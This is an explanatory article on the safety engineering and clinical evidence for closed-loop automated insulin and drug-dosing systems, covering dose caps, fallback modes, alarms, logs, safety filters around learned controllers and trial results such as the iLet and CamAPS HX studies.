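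With a rule that no more than 1 unit of correction insulin may be active at any time, the controller still calculates a dose of 4 units, but the pump delivers only 1. Glucose falls by 40, to about 80. That is close to the low end of the normal range, but the person would probably sleep through it without harm.

The same rule applies when the reading is right. If true glucose is 270, 1 unit brings it down only to about 230, and the controller has to wait for insulin to clear before it can give more. If each unit takes four hours to clear and the controller waits that long before giving the next, it gives the fourth unit twelve hours after the first. A controller that continuously replaced insulin as it cleared would be quicker, but the person would still spend several hours above 180.

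| Cap on active correction insulin | True 120, sensor reads 270 | True 270, sensor reads 270 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | Falls to 100 | Falls to 250 at first |
| 1 unit | Falls to 80 | Falls to 230 at first |
| 2 units | Falls to 40 | Falls to 190 at first |
| No cap (4 units) | Severe hypoglycaemia | Falls to 110 |

In general, if G is the true glucose, L the lowest acceptable level and S the fall that one unit causes, the cap C has to satisfy

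C ≤ (G − L) / S

With G at 120, L at 70 and S at 40, the cap can be at most 1.25 units. But S changes. After a long run, one unit might lower the same person's glucose by 60 mg/dL, and the 1-unit cap would let it fall to 60. The manufacturer should therefore calculate the cap from the largest plausible effect of the drug, not the average one. It also has to decide which starting glucose levels the cap should be safe for. Even on an ordinary day, a 1-unit dose would take someone whose true glucose is 100 down to 60.

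The cap works here because it depends only on how much insulin the pump has delivered and how fast insulin clears, not on the glucose reading, so a faulty sensor cannot raise it.

This limit does not protect against a lasting sensor error. Once the first unit has cleared, true glucose is about 80, the sensor still reads 270 and no correction insulin is active. The rule then permits another unit, which would take glucose to 40. A second limit, on total correction insulin over perhaps six or eight hours, would prevent this. Checking the response to each dose would also prevent it. One unit should lower the reading by roughly 40, so if the reading hasn't moved, the controller should stop correcting and alert someone.

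Manufacturers can reduce the drawbacks of a tight cap by having the software check whether readings are plausible. The software can reject a jump from 120 to 270 in five minutes, because glucose can't rise that fast, but this check would miss a sensor that drifted upwards over several hours. Manufacturers can also let the user raise the cap temporarily after a finger-prick test confirms that glucose is high. That would help an adult who is awake, but someone asleep would still be limited by the tighter cap.

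Setting the dose cap, like choosing the target, is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many hours of high glucose to accept in order to prevent one seizure.

### What happens when the readings stop

A cap limits the harm from a wrong reading, while a fallback mode handles a fault that the device has detected, such as a missing reading. Omnipod 5, an insulin system that the FDA cleared in January 2022, has such a mode. According to the clearance summary, which Innolitics reproduces, its controller normally recalculates the dose every five minutes. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it enters "Automated: Limited" and delivers no more than the background insulin that the user or their clinician programmed in advance. Full automatic control resumes when a valid reading arrives.

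The preset background rate is a sensible ceiling. If the pump stopped altogether, a person with type 1 diabetes could develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. If it kept running at its last automatic rate, it might go on correcting an outdated high reading. The background rate was chosen for that patient under ordinary conditions and may still be too much after exercise, which is a good reason to make it a ceiling and not a fixed dose.

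A reviewer should look closely at the first 20 minutes of the gap, when the controller may calculate up to four doses. The manufacturer should explain what the controller assumes about glucose for each calculation. The reviewer should also check how the system returns to automatic control. An automatic return means a sleeping user doesn't have to press anything, but one valid reading is weak evidence that a sensor has recovered.

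Missing data is also easier to detect than false data. A sensor that falsely reads 270 still sends a reading every five minutes, so a fallback mode triggered only by missing readings would not start. The dosing system therefore needs the cap as well as the fallback mode.

The right fallback depends on the drug. If a pump suddenly stops a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, the pressure can collapse within minutes, so continuing at a fixed rate while an alarm calls the anaesthetist may be safer. If a sedation system loses its breathing sensor, it should probably reduce or stop the sedative. The FDA gives the example of a device that loses its sensor and continues at a preset rate while it notifies the user. It adds that the manufacturer should allow for the time the user needs to react, and that the fallback mode must not hinder a person taking over.

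Some systems keep a limited automatic function available in manual mode. SmartGuard, another insulin controller whose clearance summary Innolitics reproduces, can adjust background insulin and give correction doses automatically. In manual mode, a separate function can suspend and resume insulin when it predicts low glucose. That function can only reduce insulin, so it could be left running on weaker evidence than a function that gives corrections. It still needs a working sensor, so it doesn't help when the sensor fails.

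### Alarms, and what a steady reading can hide

An alarm should sound before the system reaches a dangerous state. The FDA wants devices to alert the user when the device is close to its limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected and the patient has not responded. In the worked case, a reading that stays at 270 after a full unit of insulin has two likely explanations. The sensor may be wrong, which would make more insulin dangerous, or the tube may be blocked, which would mean the person urgently needs insulin. The controller can't determine which is true from the glucose reading alone. A finger-prick test can distinguish the two, so the alarm should prompt the user to do one.

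The FDA also warns that a closed loop can hide a patient's deterioration even when it is working well. If a patient bleeds slowly during surgery, for example, a blood-pressure loop may hold the pressure at 75 mmHg by giving more and more of a drug that narrows the vessels. The monitor's low-pressure alarm then never sounds. Without the loop, someone would have noticed either the falling pressure or the need to keep raising the dose. The FDA therefore recommends displaying the current and past amounts of drug, with alarms where necessary. A hospital should ask for an alarm on a rising dose as well as one on the controlled variable.

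The FDA cites a companion standard, IEC 60601-1-8, under which any alert that serves to control a risk is an alarm condition and must be evaluated as part of the alarm system. This applies to phone notifications that serve this purpose, though manufacturers sometimes treat them as less than alarms. A manufacturer whose safety argument depends on a message waking somebody up has to test that message. Deciding who must keep watch includes considering whether that person can respond in time.

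### Keeping a log that explains a dose

If the person in the worked case has a seizure, investigators need to know what the sensor read, what the controller asked for and what the pump delivered. The final draft of the standard's second amendment, IEC (2020), requires equipment to be able to record at least:

- the target, or the reference value derived from it
- the controller's command, or what the pump delivered
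- the body variable, or the sensor's measurement of it
- any other patient measurement that the controller uses

The manufacturer bases the log's detail and length on the hazards it has identified. The log "should" store the information for a reasonable time, so the storage time is a recommendation.

The IEC uses "or" inclusively, so a log complies even if it holds only one item from each pair. In the worked case, a log of commands alone would show 4 units although the pump delivered 1, while a log of deliveries alone would show the 1 unit but not the controller's dangerous command. A buyer should ask for a log that records both, along with any limit that changed the dose.

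The FDA's list also includes changes of mode, the number of times a clinician intervened, everything the user entered, and anything else essential for finding the cause of a failure. Investigators will also need to know which software version was running and whether the clocks in the sensor, controller and pump matched. If the pump's clock is six minutes slow, a dose can appear to come before the reading that caused it. The same records may later be used as evidence in court.

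How often the system records its values also matters. An insulin controller that doses every five minutes produces 288 sets of values a day, while a blood-pressure controller that acts every two seconds produces 43,200. If the manufacturer stores one-minute averages to reduce this volume, they would obscure a false reading that lasted ten seconds, which is long enough for five wrong decisions.

### What a reviewer can verify about the controller

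Caps and fallback modes limit the effects of a controller's bad decisions, but a reviewer also wants to know how often the controller will make them. How much the reviewer can find out depends on how engineers designed the controller. The FDA describes three design approaches.

A rule-based controller follows something like a decision table drawn from clinical guidelines. A reviewer can read every row, look for gaps and contradictions, and trace each rule to the study behind it. The FDA warns that this last step can go wrong when the controller applies a rule more often than the study did. Suppose a study tested a rule that raises an infusion by 1 mL per hour whenever pressure is low, and nurses applied it once an hour. A machine that applies the same rule every five minutes could raise the rate by 12 mL per hour over an hour, perhaps before the first increase has taken full effect. The study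 would not support using the rule that often.

In a model-based controller, engineers write equations for how the drug spreads through the body and acts, then design the controller around them. These equations allow calculations that a rule table does not. If the system behaves linearly, engineers can calculate the gain margin, which is how much more strongly a patient could respond than the model predicts before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin, which is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate. In the 1977 blood-pressure controller, a patient twice as sensitive to the drug has much the same effect as doubling the constant K2 from five to ten. If the loop is stable at ten, it should remain stable for that patient.

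These calculations are proofs about a model of the patient, and they apply to the patient only indirectly. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* notes that medical controllers relied largely on trial and error until recently because the body is so hard to model, and that existing models remain approximations. The standard's general requirements have covered uncertainty in the patient model since the 2020 amendment. If a controller were tested on the same model used to design it, the test would share the design's assumptions and could miss errors in them. The FDA says the two models will generally differ, and that the test model may include more of the body's responses.

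Engineers usually test the controller on many simulated patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* explains that they can build a patient model, vary its parameters over a wide range and run the controller on each version. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* argues that limited animal and clinical studies alone may not test a device thoroughly enough, and that engineers need to find the conditions in which it becomes unsafe. Engineers can simulate a sensor failure during a haemorrhage a thousand times, which no ethics board would allow in people, but the simulation can't reveal a response that the modellers left out.

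Machine-learned controllers are the hardest to check. Engineers train a network on data until it produces good doses, and nobody writes down the rule it uses. Reviewers can examine the training data, measure performance on patients the network has not seen, and confirm that the tested version is the one on sale. But they usually cannot tell from reading the network how it would dose a pregnant woman with a fever if the data included nobody like her.

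The IEC has covered neural networks since 2007, and defines the controller's output as having a "deterministic relationship" to the sensor signal. A network with fixed weights fits this definition, because the same inputs always produce the same dose. A network that keeps learning in use fits less easily, because it may later give a different dose for the same readings, and earlier tests would then no longer fully describe it.

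The FDA guidance gives little indication of what would count as good enough. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the network, how they trained it, how they divided the data, and why the patients in the data resemble the intended users. But it also states that the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it tells manufacturers to discuss their design and test plan with the agency. A manufacturer can therefore follow the guidance in full and still not know what evidence the FDA will want.

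### Putting a simple limiter around a learned controller

One answer is to let the network propose a dose and have a small separate program decide how much of it the pump delivers. Control engineers call this a safety filter, and researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, call it a shield. For correction insulin, the filter could permit the smallest of four amounts:

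permitted dose = min(u, D, C − A, T − H)

Here u is the dose the network outputs, D is the largest single dose allowed, C is the cap on active correction insulin and A is the amount active now. T is the most correction insulin allowed over a set period, such as eight hours, and H is the amount already given in that period. If the result is below zero, the pump gives nothing.

A reviewer can prove that this works without understanding the network. Suppose A is no higher than C before a dose. The dose can't exceed C − A, so active insulin afterwards can't exceed C. Active insulin only falls between doses, so the limit holds after every dose, however large a dose the network calculates. If a manual correction by the user has already raised A above C, the filter blocks further doses until A falls below C. The program is a few lines long, and a tester can try every boundary value in an afternoon.

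The proof holds only if A is correct. An unrecorded injection makes A too low, so the filter permits too much insulin. A blocked tube makes A too high, because the pump counts insulin that never reached the body, and the filter then blocks insulin the person needs. The proof covers only the amount of drug. A guarantee about glucose would also depend on the uncertain figure for how strongly the person responds to insulin.

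A filter that only caps the dose cannot prevent underdosing. A faulty network could request no drug for ten hours and still satisfy every limit. For insulin, the designer can add a minimum background rate that applies unless glucose is low or falling. In anaesthesia, a patient given too little drug may wake during surgery, so a lower limit matters as much as an upper one. But a lower limit makes the filter depend on the sensor again, because the device needs sensor readings to determine when the minimum dose is safe.

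More sophisticated filters use a model of the patient to predict glucose after the proposed dose, and block the dose if the prediction is too low. These can allow larger doses when they are needed, which makes the cap less restrictive. But in the worked case, such a filter would start from the false reading of 270, predict a fall to 110 and allow all 4 units. A predictive filter is a useful addition, but the crude cap should stay behind it.

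The filter should be separate from the network, preferably on its own processor in the pump, so that a crash or an update on the phone can't disable it. The log should record every time the filter reduces a dose. If this happens once a month, the filter is probably catching sensor errors. If it happens forty times a day, either the cap is too tight or the network chooses doses badly, and the bad choices go unnoticed because the filter keeps the patient out of hospital. The filter makes the network less dangerous, but the manufacturer still has to show that patients do well on the doses the network chooses.

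### Two loops in one patient

Dose limits that are safe for one controller may not be safe when two controllers treat the same patient. The FDA gives the example of a device that controls blood pressure with one drug and depth of anaesthesia with another. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so when the anaesthesia controller gives more anaesthetic, the blood-pressure controller gives more of the drug that raises pressure. That drug, and changes in blood flow to the brain, can alter the brain-wave signal that the anaesthesia controller relies on. The anaesthesia controller may then change its dose again, and both doses can start to oscillate.

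The two controllers can also give a patient far too much anaesthetic while each dose stays within its own cap. Suppose the brain-wave reading is falsely high, so the patient seems less deeply asleep than they are. The anaesthesia controller keeps adding drug, the pressure controller keeps compensating for the drop in blood pressure, and the monitor shows a normal pressure. A rule covering both doses could catch this, for example by raising an alarm when they climb together for more than a few minutes.

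The FDA asks manufacturers to study how closed-loop systems affect each other when they may be used together. A company that makes both systems can manage this, but it is much harder when a hospital connects a new blood-pressure controller to a patient who is already on another company's anaesthesia system, because perhaps neither company has tested the pair. Until someone tests them together, the hospital should run only one in automatic mode.

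### Parts from different makers and the meaning of "trusted"

Separate companies often make the parts of a single loop. The FDA cleared Omnipod 5's controller, which is software, as a separate device that works with a compatible glucose sensor and pump. The IEC calls a loop spread over several pieces of equipment "distributed" and notes that the parts may be far apart. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the final FDA guidance advises makers of such systems to consider the hazards in AAMI/UL 2800-1, a safety standard for medical devices that work together.

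Connected devices need to interpret data in the same way as well as share a radio protocol. A glucose level of 270 mg/dL is 15 mmol/L, the unit British clinics use, so a controller that confused the two units would be wrong by a factor of 18. The devices also need consistent timing. If a sensor marks a five-minute-old reading as new, the controller will respond late to changes in the patient's glucose. An update to the sensor can also weaken a dose limit in the pump, even if the pump itself hasn't changed. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer of the whole system have a process for noticing when a supplier changes a part or a drug company changes the drug, and for checking that everything is still compatible.

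People often call such systems "trusted technology", which can mean little more than that the seller has a good reputation. The standard IEEE/UL 2933 (IEEE, 2024) gives the term a more specific meaning through a framework for medical devices that exchange data, based on six principles: trust, identity, privacy, protection, safety and security. It covers hospital equipment, wearables and devices still under investigation. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published the standard with the safety organisation UL, and IEEE says the American national standards body approved it in July 2025. Northeast Big Data Innovation Hub's *Trust, Identity, Privacy, Protection, Safety, and Security (TIPPSS)* reports that more than 320 people from 33 countries took part in the working group.

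For an insulin loop, a buyer could turn the principles into questions like these:

- Does the pump accept commands only from the controller it is paired with, and can the controller confirm that a reading came from this patient's sensor?
- Can anyone alter a reading or a command on the way, and would the device notice?
- Who can see the glucose and dosing data?
- If the phone is lost, hacked or out of battery, what does the pump do?
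- Who has tested these exact versions of the sensor, controller and pump together?

Diabetes devices also have their own security standards, the IEEE 2621 series. IEEE SA's *Addressing the Need for Protecting Cybersecurity in Connected Diabetes Devices* describes how an attacker might exploit an old phone to change glucose readings or send false commands to a pump, though it says nobody had reported such an attack. It also mentions patients who combine parts with different security protocols. The series has three assurance levels (basic, enhanced-basic and moderate), so a buyer should ask which level a product has reached, not only whether it complies.

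Security checks establish where a reading came from and that nobody has changed it, but not that it is correct. A sensor that reads 270 mg/dL when glucose is 120 may be genuine, correctly paired and fully encrypted. A dose cap inside the pump limits the harm from a wrong reading and a forged one equally well, as long as an attacker can't change the cap over the radio link that carries the readings.

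## Judging the evidence of benefit and harm

A dosing system can meet its specification and still leave patients worse off than the care it replaces, so researchers have to test it in patients and measure the outcomes. Trials of automated insulin delivery now show fairly clearly that it improves glucose control. They provide much less evidence about rare, serious harm, because few have followed enough people for long enough.

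### From simulated patients to ordinary life

Developers usually test an insulin controller on simulated patients first, over days or weeks of virtual meals. In 2008 the FDA agreed to accept results from a simulator built at the universities of Virginia and Padua in place of animal tests of insulin controllers. The simulator contained 300 simulated adults, adolescents and children.

A bad result in simulation is more informative than a good one. If a controller causes dangerously low blood glucose in 12 of the 300 simulated patients after a large meal, the developer has a specific fault to fix. If it causes this in none of them, that doesn't show that fewer than 1% of real patients would have trouble, because the simulated patients are not a sample of real people.

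Engineers then connect the real controller, pump and radio link to a simulated patient. This exposes faults that a pure simulation misses, such as a 0.02-unit dose command sent to a pump whose smallest step is 0.05 units. Because the patient is still simulated, the test provides no new evidence about how the body responds.

Animal tests are most useful where existing models of the body are poor or the emergency is too dangerous to cause in people. Researchers can bleed an anaesthetised dog to test a blood-pressure controller, or give a pig an opioid overdose to test an implant. Such tests can show that the whole device works in a living body, but results from a healthy young pig are a poor guide to how the device will work in a 70-year-old with heart failure.

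In the first human trials, staff stay close enough to step in, because researchers can provoke low glucose only when someone is standing by to treat it. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* describes FCL@Home, a small trial in which people aged 14 to 60 used a fully closed loop for five supervised days and then for a week at home. They did 82 exercise sessions during the supervised days. Sixteen times during these sessions, someone's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL and they had to stop and take sugar, but nobody's fell below 54.

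Supervised studies also miss problems, because staff notice a loose tube and meals tend to arrive on time. At home people drink alcohol, skip dinner and sleep through alarms, so only testing at home shows how the system performs with its users' everyday behavior.

### The iLet trial

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, needs only the user's body weight to start dosing. It calculates every dose itself, and neither the user nor the doctor can change one. The user can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, and announces meals as "usual for me", "more" or "less". This makes the iLet a hybrid closed loop, though it leaves very little for a clinician to adjust.

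*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports the pivotal trial of the iLet bionic pancreas, the main study a manufacturer submits to a regulator. Researchers at 16 US centres randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. Over 13 weeks, glycated haemoglobin fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the usual-treatment group. Time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, was 65% with the iLet and 54% without it. When the researchers adjusted for differences at the start, the gain was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL was about the same in both groups.

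The trial also counted episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, in which the person's thinking was impaired and someone else had to treat them. Ten iLet users had one episode each, and two people in the usual-care group had three between them. Allowing for group size, the rates were 17.7 episodes per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care, where a patient-year is one person followed for one year.

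Russell and colleagues write that the rates of severe hypoglycaemia did not differ significantly (P = 0.39), but 13 episodes are too few to show whether the rates were the same. The ratio of the two rates is 1.6. A rough 95% confidence interval, which depends almost entirely on the number of episodes in each group, runs from about 0.45 to 6. The iLet might therefore halve the rate or multiply it by six.

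Even that interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the episodes were independent, and one adult had two of the three usual-care episodes. In a follow-up study included in *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a set of conference abstracts, 90 of the usual-care participants switched to the iLet, and the same adult had two more episodes on the device.

Pooling studies has not settled whether the iLet bionic pancreas causes more severe hypoglycaemia than standard care. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a meta-analysis, estimates the odds with the device at 2.22 times those with standard care, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 5.94. Researchers have also published the pivotal trial's results for adults and children separately, so anyone using a pooled figure should check that it doesn't count the same people twice.

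The trial was large enough for its main purpose, with more than a 99% chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference in glycated haemoglobin. It was too small to reliably detect a doubling of severe hypoglycaemia, from 10 to 20 episodes per 100 patient-years. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting that increase would require about 65 episodes over roughly 440 patient-years, and this trial had about 84 patient-years.

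The trial's adverse-event count also greatly overstates the iLet's risk compared with usual care. The iLet group had 244 adverse events and the usual-care group had 10. In the iLet group, 214 of the events were episodes of high glucose, nearly all because the tube or needle that delivers insulin had failed. But the protocol required staff to report such failures only in the iLet group, and only that group received ketone meters and instructions to contact the trial team. The sensors, which both groups wore, recorded less prolonged high glucose with the iLet.

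Two children needed injections of long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high even though the iLet was already giving as much insulin as its algorithm allowed. In the follow-up study, one child developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed.

### What happens when nobody announces meals

In the first human trial of MiniMed Vivera, 24 adults with type 1 diabetes went through three consecutive three-week phases. They announced every meal in the first phase, no meals in the second, and whichever meals they chose in the third. Isaacs reports average time in range of 82.3%, 73.8% and 76.7%, respectively. Participants spent about two hours less per day in range when they announced no meals than when they announced every meal. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3%, and no serious device-related adverse events occurred.

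Spending two fewer hours a day in range might be a reasonable trade for never counting carbohydrates again, but these 24 people were not the ones most likely to want it. Their average starting glycated haemoglobin was 6.9%, and they already spent about 83% of their time in range on the company's existing system. Someone who forgets half their mealtime doses might lose nothing by going without announcements. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so practice with the device could have affected the results. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, used a better design for this question, giving everyone 12 weeks of practice with announcements on an open-source system before randomising them.

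The French company Diabeloop (2026) gives a similar estimate for its system, on which meal announcements are optional. Across its studies, time in range was on average 3 to 6 percentage points lower when people announced no meals. In ordinary use, customers announced no meals on about 9% of 800,000 patient-days.

Most other trials have compared a fully closed loop with whatever the participants used before. In FCL@Home, time in range rose by 6 percentage points on average, mostly because of improvements overnight. It rose by about 13 percentage points in people whose glycated haemoglobin had been above 8%.

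*Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* (Booijink, de Haan and colleagues, 2026) tested the Inreda AP, which delivers insulin to lower glucose and glucagon to raise it. Dutch adolescents used the device for two weeks and their usual treatment for two weeks, in random order. Median time in range was 74.9% with the device and 61.3% without it, although 11 of the 15 people in the analysis normally used a hybrid loop. With the device, time in range was 95% at night but only 68% during the day, when meals were unannounced.

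*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a trial in which 24 people aged 13 to 19 with poor control (glycated haemoglobin of at least 7.5%) spent eight weeks on a fully closed loop called CamAPS HX and eight on their ordinary pump with a sensor. According to Awesome Capital's *How Close Is Fully Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery?* (2025), time in range was 45.2% on the loop and 32.3% on the pump. Both figures are below the guideline target of more than 70%, but the loop gave participants about three more hours in range each day. A committee that rejected every system below 70% would therefore take this one away from people it helps.

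Researchers have also tried CamAPS HX in type 2 diabetes. In a crossover trial of 26 adults on dialysis, described in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, time in range was 52.8% with the closed loop and 37.7% with conventional treatment. One person had severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period, but according to *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy*, the loop had been off for at least 24 hours by then. The algorithm didn't cause that episode, but a comparison of treatments should still count it, because people prescribed a closed loop will sometimes be without it.

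A second trial in type 2 diabetes had no severe hypoglycaemia in either period, but *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* reports that one patient was hospitalised with an abscess where the pump's tube entered the skin. Six device faults occurred, all with the loop, and none hurt anyone.

| System tested | People and time | Comparison | Time in range: loop v comparison |
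|---|---|---|---|
| iLet (hybrid) | 326 people, 13 weeks | Usual care with a sensor | 65% v 54% |
| Vivera, no announcements | 24 adults, 3 weeks per phase | Same system, all meals announced | 73.8% v 82.3% |
| Inreda AP | 15 adolescents analysed, 2 weeks each way | Usual care, mostly hybrid loops | 74.9% v 61.3% |
| CamAPS HX, type 1 | 24 adolescents, 8 weeks each way | Ordinary pump and sensor | 45.2% v 32.3% |
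| CamAPS HX, type 2 on dialysis | 26 adults, 20 days each way | Conventional insulin treatment | 52.8% v 37.7% |

The systems can't be ranked by these percentages, because the people and the comparisons were so different. Results for one product also don't automatically apply to the next. When CamDiab, the maker of CamAPS HX, introduced CamAPS Liberty in March, Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* asked what clinical evidence there was for it compared with the standard mode, and what fallbacks it had. A hospital should ask the same questions before recommending Liberty.

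### What "no serious events" can rule out

Small trials often end without a single serious event. How reassuring that is depends on the number of patient-years. Suppose the true rate of an event is r per patient-year and a study covers N patient-years. If events strike independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−rN)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN = 3.0, so

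upper bound ≈ 3 / N

The Vivera trial followed 24 people for nine weeks, or about 4.15 patient-years. Even if none of them had severe hypoglycaemia, the trial could exclude only rates above 72 per 100 patient-years (3 / 4.15 = 0.72), four times the rate in the iLet group. The new phase, without announcements, lasted three weeks and supplied only 1.4 patient-years.

Larger studies provide better evidence. Isaacs also describes a 13-week trial of the twiist insulin system in 307 adults with type 2 diabetes, none of whom had severe hypoglycaemia. The COYOTE trial (protocol: *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*) is designed to randomise 244 adults with type 2 diabetes to 26 weeks of either a fully closed loop or standard insulin with a glucose sensor.

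| Study | Patient-years on the system | Highest rate that zero events would leave possible, per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Inreda AP in adolescents | 0.6 | 520 |
| Vivera, phase without announcements | 1.4 | 217 |
| Vivera, all phases | 4.2 | 72 |
| COYOTE, loop group, if completed as planned | 61 | 5 |
| twiist in type 2 diabetes | 77 | 4 |
| Study needed to exclude a rate above 1 | 300 | 1 |

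Researchers need about 300 patient-years without an event to exclude a rate above 1 per 100 patient-years. If one event occurs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7 / N, where N is the number of patient-years, so they need about 470. They would need about 30,000 patient-years without a death to exclude a death rate above 1 per 10,000.

Researchers could reach 300 patient-years by following 300 people for a year or 1,200 people for three months, but the total doesn't reflect the differences between these studies. The larger, shorter study is more likely to include an unusual patient, while the longer one would catch problems that take months to appear, such as skin damage that slows absorption at the infusion site.

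Requiring 30,000 patient-years of data before an insulin pump can be sold would be unreasonable, because people would go on having severe hypoglycaemia on their existing treatment while they waited. Regulators can accept a high upper bound on the rate of severe events if the benefit is large, the dose limits are sound and someone keeps counting those events after launch. But the manufacturer should state the bound, because a committee that reads only "no severe events in 24 adults" may not realise that the result is compatible with a rate of up to 72 per 100 patient-years.

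### Time in range and the 2026 roadmap

Time in range is a surrogate outcome. Researchers measure it in place of the blindness, kidney failure and seizures that patients want to avoid, because those harms take decades to appear or are too rare to measure reliably.

The evidence for glucose control as a surrogate is unusually good, but it also shows the danger of relying on that measure alone. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, published in 1993, intensive insulin treatment cut new eye damage by about three-quarters in people with type 1 diabetes who had none at the start, but roughly tripled severe hypoglycaemia. In type 2 diabetes, the ACCORD trial stopped its intensive treatment early in 2008 because more people were dying on it than on standard treatment, although their glycated haemoglobin had fallen as planned. Better glucose control is therefore a good reason to expect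 less long-term damage, but a regulator still has to assess separately how the treatment achieved it.

In *Roadmap to fully closing the loop to optimize health in type 1 diabetes* (October 2026), Brynn Marks and colleagues try to define what a fully closed loop should achieve. Marks works at the charity Breakthrough T1D, which issued the first version in 2009. The new version applies the same outcome standards to every system, whether it uses insulin alone, several hormones or an additional drug.

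Its classes depend mainly on time in the tight range, from more than 50% for Class 3 to more than 90% for Class 1. Isaacs explains that Marks and colleagues preferred the tight range to the usual range because emerging evidence links it more closely to damage in small blood vessels. Spending 50% of the time in the tight range is roughly equivalent to spending 70% in the usual range.

Current systems are at the bottom of this scale. The Inreda AP kept the Dutch adolescents in the tight range 54.3% of the time. Close Concerns' *ATTD-Asia 2025 Day #3 Highlights* (2025) cites a conference talk in which the figure was about 57% for a two-hormone system and 96% for people without diabetes. Class 1 therefore describes something close to a working pancreas.

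The roadmap also requires less than 1% of time below 54 mg/dL. One per cent could mean about 14 minutes every day or a single episode of an hour and 40 minutes each week, which carry very different risks. The iLet met this threshold, with a median of 0.3%, in the same trial that recorded 17.7 severe episodes per 100 patient-years. A regulator using the roadmap should also ask for the number of severe episodes and the length of the worst lows.

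Class 1a adds an exercise test in which the person does 30 minutes of standardised moderate exercise and must spend no time below 54 mg/dL. They start in the tight range and have eaten no carbohydrate for two hours, which limits the active insulin in their body. These conditions make the test repeatable, but easier than exercising straight after a meal. Nobody in FCL@Home fell below 54 mg/dL during exercise, yet people still stopped because of lows. A system could therefore meet the glucose requirement while its users remain afraid to exercise.

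The roadmap gives patients' own reports equal weight with glucose. Trials must enrol a representative population, and participants who start with high diabetes distress or poor quality of life must improve meaningfully, while those already doing well must not get worse. These requirements are probably the most useful part of the document, because they prevent a manufacturer from qualifying with a handful of enthusiasts on low-carbohydrate diets. They would also expose problems like those in FCL@Home, where some participants reported less flexibility, less sense of control and a lower quality of life even as their glucose improved.

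### Who took part, who paid and what the loop was up against

Trials leave out many people who will later use the device. Booijink and colleagues excluded adolescents with impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia, those unwilling to act on alarms and anyone who would be alone at night. These exclusions were sensible in a first trial of this age group, but they removed the people for whom an unanswered alarm is most dangerous. In the iLet trial, just over half the participants had household incomes of at least $100,000.

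The selection of trial participants can also hide benefits. The iLet helped people with high glycated haemoglobin more than people who were already doing well, so a trial of skilled volunteers may underestimate what a device can do in an ordinary clinic. Manufacturers sometimes use this argument to seek approval for everybody. It would be better to approve the device for people like those in the trial and run the next trial in the groups it left out.

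Missing data matter more in small trials. Booijink and colleagues randomised 20 adolescents but analysed 15, one short of the 16 their sample-size calculation required. They had also planned to measure both treatments with the same hidden sensor, but participants did not calibrate it consistently. The researchers instead used the device's built-in sensor for one period and each participant's own sensor for the other. If the two kinds of sensor read slightly differently, some of the 13.6-point gain may come from the sensors. The gap at night was 20 points, so sensor error is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but a buyer should want the result repeated with an independent sensor.

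Large databases from ordinary use solve the problem of small samples but introduce other problems. Boughton, in *Real-world evidence on the CamAPS FX hybrid closed-loop system*, analysed data from 35,714 people and found a median time in range of 69.6%. The analysis included only users with at least 60 days of sensor data who had the loop running at least 30% of the time. It therefore left out anyone who disliked the system and gave it up after a month, and it had no comparison group.

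Manufacturers pay for many of these studies, or supply the devices and employ some of the authors. Beta Bionics helped fund the iLet trial, and two of the trial's authors were employees and shareholders of the company. Inreda staff co-authored the Dutch trial. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies do. But public funders rarely pay to test a company's product, so ignoring company trials would leave committees with very little evidence. They can instead look at who controlled the data. For the iLet, a separate coordinating centre ran the randomisation, database and analysis, and the US National Institutes of Health paid part of the cost.

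The choice of comparison treatment can change a result more than the choice of device. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found that automated delivery raised time in range by 22 percentage points compared with conventional insulin treatment. In type 1 diabetes, Leicester Diabetes Centre's *Hybrid closed‑loop technology outperforms traditional insulin pump therapy, Leicester analysis shows* reports a gain of 8.8 points over pumps with sensors, from 27 trials. The two analyses cover different patients, but they also use different comparison treatments, and a pump with a sensor is harder to improve on than injections.

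The treatment that a new fully closed loop would replace differs from place to place, and so does the most relevant comparison. In a clinic where most patients already use a hybrid loop, a trial against ordinary pumps cannot show whether they should switch. In a country where most people inject insulin, such a trial might be more relevant than one against the latest hybrid loop. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that people often misjudge their carbohydrates or fail to enter them, so manufacturers can fairly object that hybrid loops perform better in trials than in everyday use. A comparison group using hybrid loops should therefore use them as it normally would, without extra coaching.

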